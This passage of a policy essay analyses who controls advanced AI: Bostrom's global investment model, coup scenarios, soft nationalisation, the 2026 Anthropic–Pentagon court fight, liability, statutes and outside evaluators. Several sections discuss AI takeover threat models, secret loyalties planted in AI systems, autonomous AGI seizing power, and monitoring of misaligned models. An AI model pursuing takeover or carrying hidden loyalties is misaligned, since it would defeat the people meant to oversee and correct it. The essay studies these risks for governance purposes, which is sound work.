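Worldwide shareholding therefore loses its advantage if founders keep this much voting power. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread as widely as profits, and he chose the vote numbers only as an illustration.

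Even when each share carries one vote, funds cast the votes of many people who invest through them. Bostrom cites research showing that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares them to elected representatives, though unhappy investors usually can't vote them out and can only move their money to another fund.

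His figures are a better guide to who would receive the money than to who could seize power. Dividends would reach shareholders in many countries, and governments could tax the profits and spend the revenue on people who own no shares. But an even distribution of profits gives little protection against a coup, because a chief executive preparing one wouldn't need most of the dividends.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

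A revised version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* appeared on the LessWrong forum in August 2025, and Bostrom answered many of his critics there. Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who Dai thinks have made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who followed the existing rules. He said governments could still tax them more, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above a trillion dollars, but that a rate near 100 per cent would amount to confiscation.

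Another reader thought no foreign government could trust an American promise under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still buy American assets and that the US government can still borrow for 30 years at rates that aren't especially high by historical standards. The US government's respect for property might therefore be more reliable than its other promises. This evidence is weaker for an AGI company than for bonds, because a government that defaults will struggle to borrow again, while one that seized a superintelligence might not need to borrow.

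A reader also asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker protection. Bostrom answered that this makes the model less likely to come about there, but no less desirable if it did.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises the debate and rates several models, partly on Algon's own judgement. It rates the concentration of power as low with one AGI company, very low with several, and high with a Manhattan Project. The rating for a single company seems too low, because in Bostrom's version the government could help that company by letting it buy up its competitors and by restricting their access to chips. The company would then be as far ahead of outside auditors as Project Prometheus would be.

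One critic on the LessWrong page feared that a temporary arrangement would become permanent, because the most valuable company in history could block any later reform. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, but that intention wouldn't bind the company.

Another reader found nothing in the proposal to stop a company, or an AGI acting on its own, from taking over the world. Bostrom replied that the host government could watch companies closely, and that officials in a government laboratory might also try to seize power. He thought the joint veto might be an advantage here, "although the issue is complicated". He added that an AGI acting on its own was a concern for every model of governance. A member of MIRI's governance team disagreed, because an international halt would prevent anyone from building such an AGI. Bostrom accepts that people who want to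 stop AGI completely should prefer a different plan.

### Whether the power to take over a company prevents a coup

The table tests the joint veto, and the state's power to seize a company, against four kinds of attempt.

| Attempt | Company's veto | State's veto | State's power to seize the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president demands AI that obeys only him | Can stop it | No use if he speaks for the state | Gives him the means |
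| A chief executive plants a secret loyalty | No use | Works only if testers find it | Works only before the army depends on the AI |
| A chief executive builds a private robot force | No use | Works if officials notice early | Works while the state is still stronger |
| A president and a chief executive act together | No use | No use | No use |

MacAskill and Hadshar's argument is strongest for the private robot force, where officials might see the factories being built, and weakest when the head of state is the plotter. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president has exclusive access to the best hacking tools because his government has centralised AI development on national security grounds. He uses them to disable some of the army's AI systems and take control of others. A president who could seize an AI company on his own authority would reach the same position more quickly.

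Two vetoes are safer than one only if they are independent. If the company and the government would each approve a dangerous project 30 per cent of the time, and they decide independently, both would approve it only 9 per cent of the time. If the president can frighten the company into agreeing, that rises to 30 per cent. Bostrom's protections against seizure therefore help to keep the vetoes independent, but if they also prevented the state from enforcing its own rules, the company could ignore the state's veto.

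One way to reduce this conflict is to separate the power to stop an AI from the power to use it. Davidson made a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution interview. He argued that broad limits on what AI may do for anyone don't help officials stage a coup, but AI that takes orders from the head of state does. He also noted that many people in government could help set the limits. Elections might come too late to matter, since he expects the danger to arise and be resolved within a single four-year term.

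Soldiers sent to switch off a data centre could instead keep it running for whoever sent them. The order could require approval from Congress or a court, but a president who had already decided to break the law might ignore them. A kill switch held abroad could help. MacAskill and Bostrom both suggest one to stop the United States from seizing a project, and it would work just as well against a chief executive, because it shuts down the computers no matter who is giving the orders. Hostile countries could use it for blackmail, so it would need a high threshold for using it, like the one in Bostrom's scheme.

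Davidson and colleagues would also strengthen the company's veto through its government contracts, which could let each party block especially dangerous uses. They prefer public-private partnerships to nationalisation, and would avoid a single project unless other risks made it necessary. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could still be safer than the present arrangement, in which very little restrains either companies or the president. He thought several regulated projects would be even better.

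Much of that benefit could come from just two companies. Their AIs could check each other for secret loyalties, and one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson said that if one chief executive plants a secret loyalty, there is little reason to think the others have too, but a training fault that misaligns one company's AI may well misalign the others. Having more companies therefore protects better against human plotters than against misaligned AI.

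None of these switches or vetoes would stop a drone that already carries its own computer. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving autonomous weapons a remote off switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation. Whoever held that switch could disarm the country's robot forces, so giving it to a president or a supplier alone would be dangerous.

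## When legal ownership and actual control come apart

A company's refusal to sell a dangerous AI system is a weak safeguard if the government can ruin the company in return. A government can decide a great deal about a model it doesn't own, although most catastrophe scenarios treat a company and a state as alternative owners. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in two courts over how far that power extends.

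### Control without a takeover

Under soft nationalisation, a government controls private AI companies through contracts, orders and rules without taking legal ownership of them. Researchers who forecast this think it more likely than the single government project that Aschenbrenner predicts. They expect American officials to respond to each new scare with whichever power addresses it, gradually tightening control. The US government already has several of the powers it would need.

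| Power | What officials can do | What they influence |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set terms for suppliers, or stop buying | Military and other official uses |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first | Who gets the product, and perhaps on what terms |
| Export rules | Require a licence to send chips or technology abroad | Foreign customers and data centres |
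| Security clearances | Decide who may do classified work | Staff |
| Foreign-investment review | Block a foreign investor, or make it sell | Shareholders |

New rules could go further. In one of the researchers' fictional scenarios, US intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China is building swarms of autonomous drones. The US government makes American AI companies do military work, demands security clearances for their leading researchers, puts its own people on their boards and requires permits for the best chips. Shareholders still own the companies and collect the profits, but they no longer decide what the companies work on.

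The researchers give three reasons to doubt an outright takeover. American officials tend to believe that private competition keeps the country ahead. The industry also has over $1 trillion of private money in it, and companies such as Google and Microsoft have built AI into the rest of their business. Finally, officials can probably get what they want by milder means.

The argument about size is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI is their main business and a government wouldn't have to separate it from a search engine. But a president would probably need Congress to agree to the takeover of any AI company, whereas the powers in the table already exist. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

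The researchers provide an important exception to the claim that milder means would be enough. In another of their stories, a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government considers the technology too dangerous for any private owner, so it buys the whole company and bans similar research elsewhere. Many catastrophe scenarios describe superintelligence the same way. Soft nationalisation may therefore be a good forecast for the next few years but a poor one for the most important moment in those scenarios.

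Readers objected that the term covers too much, since a single contract or a duty to report incidents is ordinary regulation, and the researchers agreed. A stricter test would be whether officials make most of the important decisions about developing and releasing a model.

### How often Washington has controlled a new technology

One historical count applies a test of that kind to 27.5 important technologies that appeared between 1880 and 2023. The count includes fractions because some technologies had several developers. The US government counts as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with a company can qualify, but regulation alone doesn't.

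| Technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Advanced AI is expensive, and the United States is developing it during a rivalry with China, so the higher figures look more relevant. But if one of the three expensive government technologies had been private, the share for expensive technologies would fall to 25 per cent, and the difference from cheaper ones would almost disappear. The overall figure is also imprecise. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 45 per cent.

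The technologies on the list aren't a random sample, either. The list omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, and its invention dates refer to different stages for different technologies. The figures also don't reflect the lead private companies already have in AI.

The count's main limitation for the question of ownership is that it stops at the moment of invention. If a company built AGI on its own and came under Pentagon orders a month later, the case would count as private. The count does show that control and legal ownership have been separated before. Contractors, who often keep the intellectual property, completed about a fifth of the government-controlled technologies.

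### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed officials to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of what followed, most of it undisputed.

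In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. His negotiator, Emil Michael, later claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes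 press reports in the court record that identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

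Amodei publicly refused on 26 February but accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work, but that Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. By then, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare.

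### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged him in San Francisco and in Washington.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
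| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth announced the bans. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that they didn't really fear sabotage. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

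The majority in Washington drew a different conclusion from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

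Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's reasoning explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why the government tried to cut Anthropic off from customers with no connection to the military. Lin's explanation fits those wider bans better. The government also had a simpler remedy. At the hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

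On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court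 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

### Who controlled Claude

Anthropic had title to Claude throughout, but different parties controlled different decisions about it.

| Decision | Who could make it in practice | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| What the installed copy did each day | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's contract terms, and the model's own refusals |
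| Whether to switch that copy off | The Pentagon and its contractors | Their need for it |
| How to train the next version | Anthropic | The Pentagon could test it and turn it down |
| Whether to sell without restrictions | Anthropic | The threat of exclusion or compulsion |

Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't see what officials typed, change the model or turn it off. The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but evidence that the government never rebutted showed that this was impossible. The two prohibitions were only contractual promises, and Anthropic might never have found out if officers had broken them.

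The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The appeals court found this persuasive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the court thought the Pentagon couldn't rely on AI "trapped in amber". Training can restrict how customers use a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

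A developer's power over its government customers depends on how fast AI is improving. When each model is out of date within months, an army has to keep coming back to the developer for the next one. If progress stopped, the army could keep running its existing copy for years, and the developer would have little bargaining power.

In Grossman and Hart's terms, the dispute was about ownership, even though nobody tried to buy shares. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" gives the customer every right that the contract leaves open, and Anthropic wanted to keep two of those rights. What the clause permits also depends heavily on who decides what is lawful. For a secret programme, that will usually be the government's own lawyers, at least at first.

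Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the prohibited uses, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours. If four companies could each do the job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. If fear of punishment cut each company's chance of refusing to 20 per cent, all four would refuse less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Having several developers therefore makes it easier for a government to find a willing supplier, even though it also makes it harder for any one developer to seize power.

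The punishment worked partly by frightening Anthropic's customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company worried about the bans, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later conceded that the designation under the first law didn't stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work. That scope was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced, but some customers had already started looking for alternatives.

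Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its business came from other customers. A company that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. This matters for the coup scenarios, in which a president might need a company to supply AI that obeys only him, because a company that works mainly for the government may be unable to refuse even if it is privately owned.

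### What a stake in an AI company would change

In June and July 2026 the debate turned to government stakes in AI companies. President Trump spoke about the idea, Sam Altman reportedly suggested a stake of 5 per cent, and Senator Bernie Sanders had his own plan.

A 5 per cent stake in a company would earn the government less than it already collects from that company in tax. A company with a taxable profit of $20 billion owes $4.2 billion at the federal rate of 21 per cent. If it paid the rest to its shareholders, a 5 per cent stake would earn the government another $790 million. If it paid no dividends, the government would earn nothing from the stake until it sold some of its shares.

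A 5 per cent stake would give the government even less control. With one vote per share, it would have 5 per cent of the votes, too few to choose a director against the wishes of the other shareholders. In Bostrom's illustration, where there are three classes of stock and founders hold most of the votes, the same stake in ordinary shares would carry only 0.4 per cent of the votes. The government could already do far more to the company as its regulator or customer.

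A stake could still change the government's motives. If a safety order would cut a company's value by $200 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $10 billion by issuing it. A catastrophe would cost far more, but it might never happen, while the loss from the order would be immediate and public. Tax revenue already creates a similar conflict, and a stake would add to it.

Control depends on the terms attached to the shares much more than on their number, as some earlier deals show.

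| Arrangement | Size of stake | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel, 2025 | About 10% | A share of dividends and growth | No board seat, and it usually votes with the board |
| US government in US Steel, 2025 | One "golden share" | None | A presidential veto over decisions such as closing plants |
| State-backed investor in ByteDance's main Chinese unit, 2021 | 1% | Very little | One of three board seats |

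A government stake like the one in Intel makes sense as a way to share AI's profits with the public, though a tax would reach every company, not only those that agreed to sell shares. Of the rights a stake can carry, only a veto matters for preventing a disaster. A golden share could let officials block a dangerous training run, but it could also let a president demand favours in return for not using the veto.

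### Whether the state should own the companies

Full nationalisation would give the government the income and the control together. The dispute with Anthropic provides arguments on both sides.

Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives" deciding what soldiers may do. Whatever one thinks of his methods, his complaint is a serious argument for public ownership, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Few people would want a missile company to choose the army's targets.

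Nationalisation would remove an independent party that can challenge the government in court. For catastrophic risk, this is a bigger concern than the usual one, that nationalisation would slow innovation by removing competitors and the rewards for success, since some slowing might be welcome. Anthropic could go to court because it was a separate organisation with its own constitutional rights. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, the engineers who objected could have resigned or leaked documents, but no company could have sued, and the public would probably never have seen the four-page memo.

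Legal ownership matters even when it brings little day-to-day control, because it gives someone outside the government the standing to object. But private ownership is a poor way to decide what an army may do with AI, because it leaves the decision to whichever company happens to have the best model. Congress could pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whether it bought its AI, built it or took it over.

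### Private companies under Party influence

The Chinese state can direct private companies without owning much of them. Many large private firms have an internal Communist Party committee. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

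An American company can sometimes win in court against its government, as Anthropic did in San Francisco, but a Chinese company has little hope of a court overruling the Party's leaders. Scenarios that treat a Chinese developer as an arm of the state are therefore right that the state would win a direct confrontation.

The scenarios may be wrong about who makes everyday decisions. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, Chinese developers compete with one another for users and staff, and the merger of projects imagined in *AI 2027* doesn't seem to have happened. A state that can intervene at any time may leave companies alone for years, so its power to intervene doesn't show that it chose to train or release a particular model.

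Applying owner substitution to China therefore means asking whether a step needs the state's direction or only its tolerance. A race between Chinese companies needs only tolerance, but state direction is necessary for a merger of their computing power, a secret military project that uses all their best researchers, or a promise to the United States to stop training more advanced models. Beijing could probably impose such a promise on its companies faster than Washington could on American ones, because Chinese companies couldn't delay it in court.

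## Safety rules when the owner changes from company to state, or back

Rules written for AI companies mostly work because somebody outside the company can sue, fine or stop it. A government that trained its own models would hold most of those powers over itself. Proposals written for a government project are hard to apply to a private developer, because they rely on powers it lacks, such as making treaties and reading secret intelligence.

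### Liability and insurance

If a company's carelessness hurts someone, the victim can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that Congress should leave this liability in place, even for companies that obey an AI safety law. Mowshowitz and Amodei both doubt that liability could ensure safety without regulation.

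Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap. Cristian Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer who would have to pay for an accident has reasons to inspect its customers, charge more for risky behaviour and even fund safety research. But insured customers have less to lose, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Trout would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual insurer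 owned by its customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research.

A federal laboratory could pay far more in damages than any company, but the people it harmed might have no right to sue. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees, with an exception for "discretionary" functions. The exception doesn't apply if an employee disobeyed a law, regulation or policy that prescribed exactly what to do. But if officials had a choice that involved weighing public policy, the government is immune, even if they chose badly.

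In 1947, fertiliser that the government had produced for foreign aid exploded in the port of Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that officials had made the relevant safety decisions while planning the programme, so the government was immune. Two years later, Congress passed a special law to compensate the victims.

The most important decisions in a government AGI project would probably be of the same kind. For example, deciding how long to test a model while China catches up is a policy judgement. Victims would have a better case if the project's staff broke a written rule, such as a ban on connecting untested models to the internet. Officials who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have a reason to keep the safety rules vague. Even a successful claim might not hurt the project, because a general Treasury fund usually pays the damages. The Act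 also excludes injuries abroad, so most victims of a global disaster would get nothing under it.

Insurance would lose its effect too, since the federal government normally bears its own losses. If a contractor ran the laboratory, the contractor might also escape liability. A 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from some claims about faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor warned of any dangers the government didn't know about. The warning requirement at least rewards contractors for reporting dangers. Congress could restore more of the safety incentive by waiving the government's immunity for an AGI project. It has already made the Energy Department responsible, up to a limit, for nuclear accidents that the department's contractors cause.

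### Which owners the statutes cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires published frameworks, along with system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

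If the federal government owned the laboratory, SB 53 would hardly apply. A publicly funded laboratory might have no revenue to count towards the law's threshold. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and in any case a state can't regulate a federal agency unless Congress agrees.

The European Union's AI Act covers public authorities as well as companies, but excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. It can therefore cover a ministry's chatbot for taxpayers, but not a company's military targeting software. If an army later gives a military system a civilian use, the Act applies to that use. On paper, a change of owner affects the Act's coverage less than it affects SB 53's. But a government that took over AI development would probably do so on national security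 grounds, which would put the project outside the Act.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Stanton reported on 30 November that federal legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators want to make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and to let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also override state laws.

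A federal power to block models would do little to restrain a federal laboratory, because an agency that answers to the president would have to stop a project the president had ordered. Overriding state laws wouldn't affect such a laboratory, since those laws couldn't bind it anyway, but it would matter more under soft nationalisation, because the companies would lose some of their few overseers outside the federal government. Anthropic's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would let Congress override state law only with federal rules that are at least as strict.

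### Voluntary frameworks and the White House accord

The leading AI companies also publish voluntary safety frameworks. These name dangerous abilities and commit the company to respond if a model acquires them, in some cases by halting development. The frameworks differ in how often they call for tests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, OpenAI's framework in 2025 called for tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, OpenAI would test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

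A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. A single government project would have no domestic competitor. It could set one safety threshold for everyone and discipline staff who ignored it. But its leaders could waive the threshold as easily as a company can, and they might do so if a foreign rival was close.

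Frameworks also depend on reputation, which works differently for a monopoly. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice to please their new employer. A national project with no domestic rivals wouldn't lose recruits to a more careful laboratory, although some researchers might refuse to work on AGI at all.

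On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
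3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A government laboratory could copy the first two layers exactly. It could hire an outside auditor, but it would have no board of directors. The fourth layer would no longer be independent if it reported to the minister who wanted the model finished.

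### Whistleblowers and classified work

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage a developer's most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An engineer who goes to the newspapers instead may lose their job or face a lawsuit, and could go to prison if the work is classified.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* finds it unclear how far existing law would protect whistleblowers on a government project. One law protects federal contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. An engineer who saw a 2 per cent chance of disaster might not qualify. The paper describes a broader test that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up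 would make a catastrophe less likely, which would probably include the engineer.

The choice of agency would matter as much as the wording. An AGI project under the Energy Department would give its staff more protection than one under the National Security Agency. The contractor law doesn't apply to work for the intelligence agencies. Staff there can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. But in 2019, after an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, the acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. An agency can also take away a worker's security clearance, and the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review whether it had good grounds.

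Safety staff could also raise concerns inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative would speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous. The government's Office of Special Counsel has called the legal protection for people who use such channels "untested".

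### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

Amodei wants to turn several of the companies' voluntary practices into law. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

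The wait matters because AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. In a hypothetical example, each generation takes six months of work at today's speed, and each new model doubles that speed.

| Generation | Time to build with no wait | Time to build with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 1.5 months | 3 months |
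| Fourth | 0.75 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 15 months |

Under the rule, the laboratory relies on older models for the first three months of each round. The delay is small at first, but it doubles the time the third and fourth generations take, when people have the least time to check what the AI is doing.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a more detailed model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. He supports the risk assessments, testing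 and evaluators, but thinks making the danger very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

A government laboratory could assess risks and observe a waiting period as well as a company could. It would also have no domestic competitor secretly breaking the rule. But the plan relies on an agency that can block the developer, and the president would normally control both the agency and the laboratory. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined process so that officials don't make them arbitrarily or in secret. American administrative law exempts military functions from some of its usual procedures, so a military project could lose that protection unless Congress wrote special procedures for it.

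The waiting period might be weakest in a crisis. A company that ignored it would be breaking the law, but a president might suspend it on the grounds that China was about to finish first. Congress could prevent this by making the wait binding on federal projects and refusing to fund research that violated it.

### What outside checking depends on

Evaluators need the owner's consent to enter, or a law that makes consent unnecessary. They also need access to the right evidence and the freedom to publish what they find. Two agreements from autumn 2026 meet some of these needs. The first followed a promise by Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but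 can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. METR's staff are there under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic. They can publish, though, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. A law like the one Amodei proposes could combine the examiners' right of entry with METR's right to publish.

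Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed the report in October, and its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, so the conclusion could no longer hold with the next model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

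A classified laboratory could show evaluators everything and still lose most of the benefit of evaluation. The evaluators would need security clearances, and people with the highest clearances usually have to submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives. METR could tell the public that secret evidence had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but an evaluator of a classified project might not be able to publish even that much. Legislators with clearances could still read the full report, so evaluation would remain a check, though a weaker one, if somebody in Congress understood the report and had the votes to act on it.

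### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but describes how to reduce the danger if it does. The table compares her seven features with an industry that stays private.

| Feature | In a government project | If developers stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangerous abilities | Staff report on a schedule, after each jump in computing and whenever an ability appears | Survives if a law requires it |
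| Pauses | Any engineer can stop a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | Weakens, because competitors carry on |
| Oversight board | Civilian experts approve large training runs and internal uses | Survives only as an outside regulator |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk | Weakens, because company auditors have no power to demand evidence by subpoena |
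| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rival states and plans for emergencies | Mostly fails, because companies can't conduct diplomacy |
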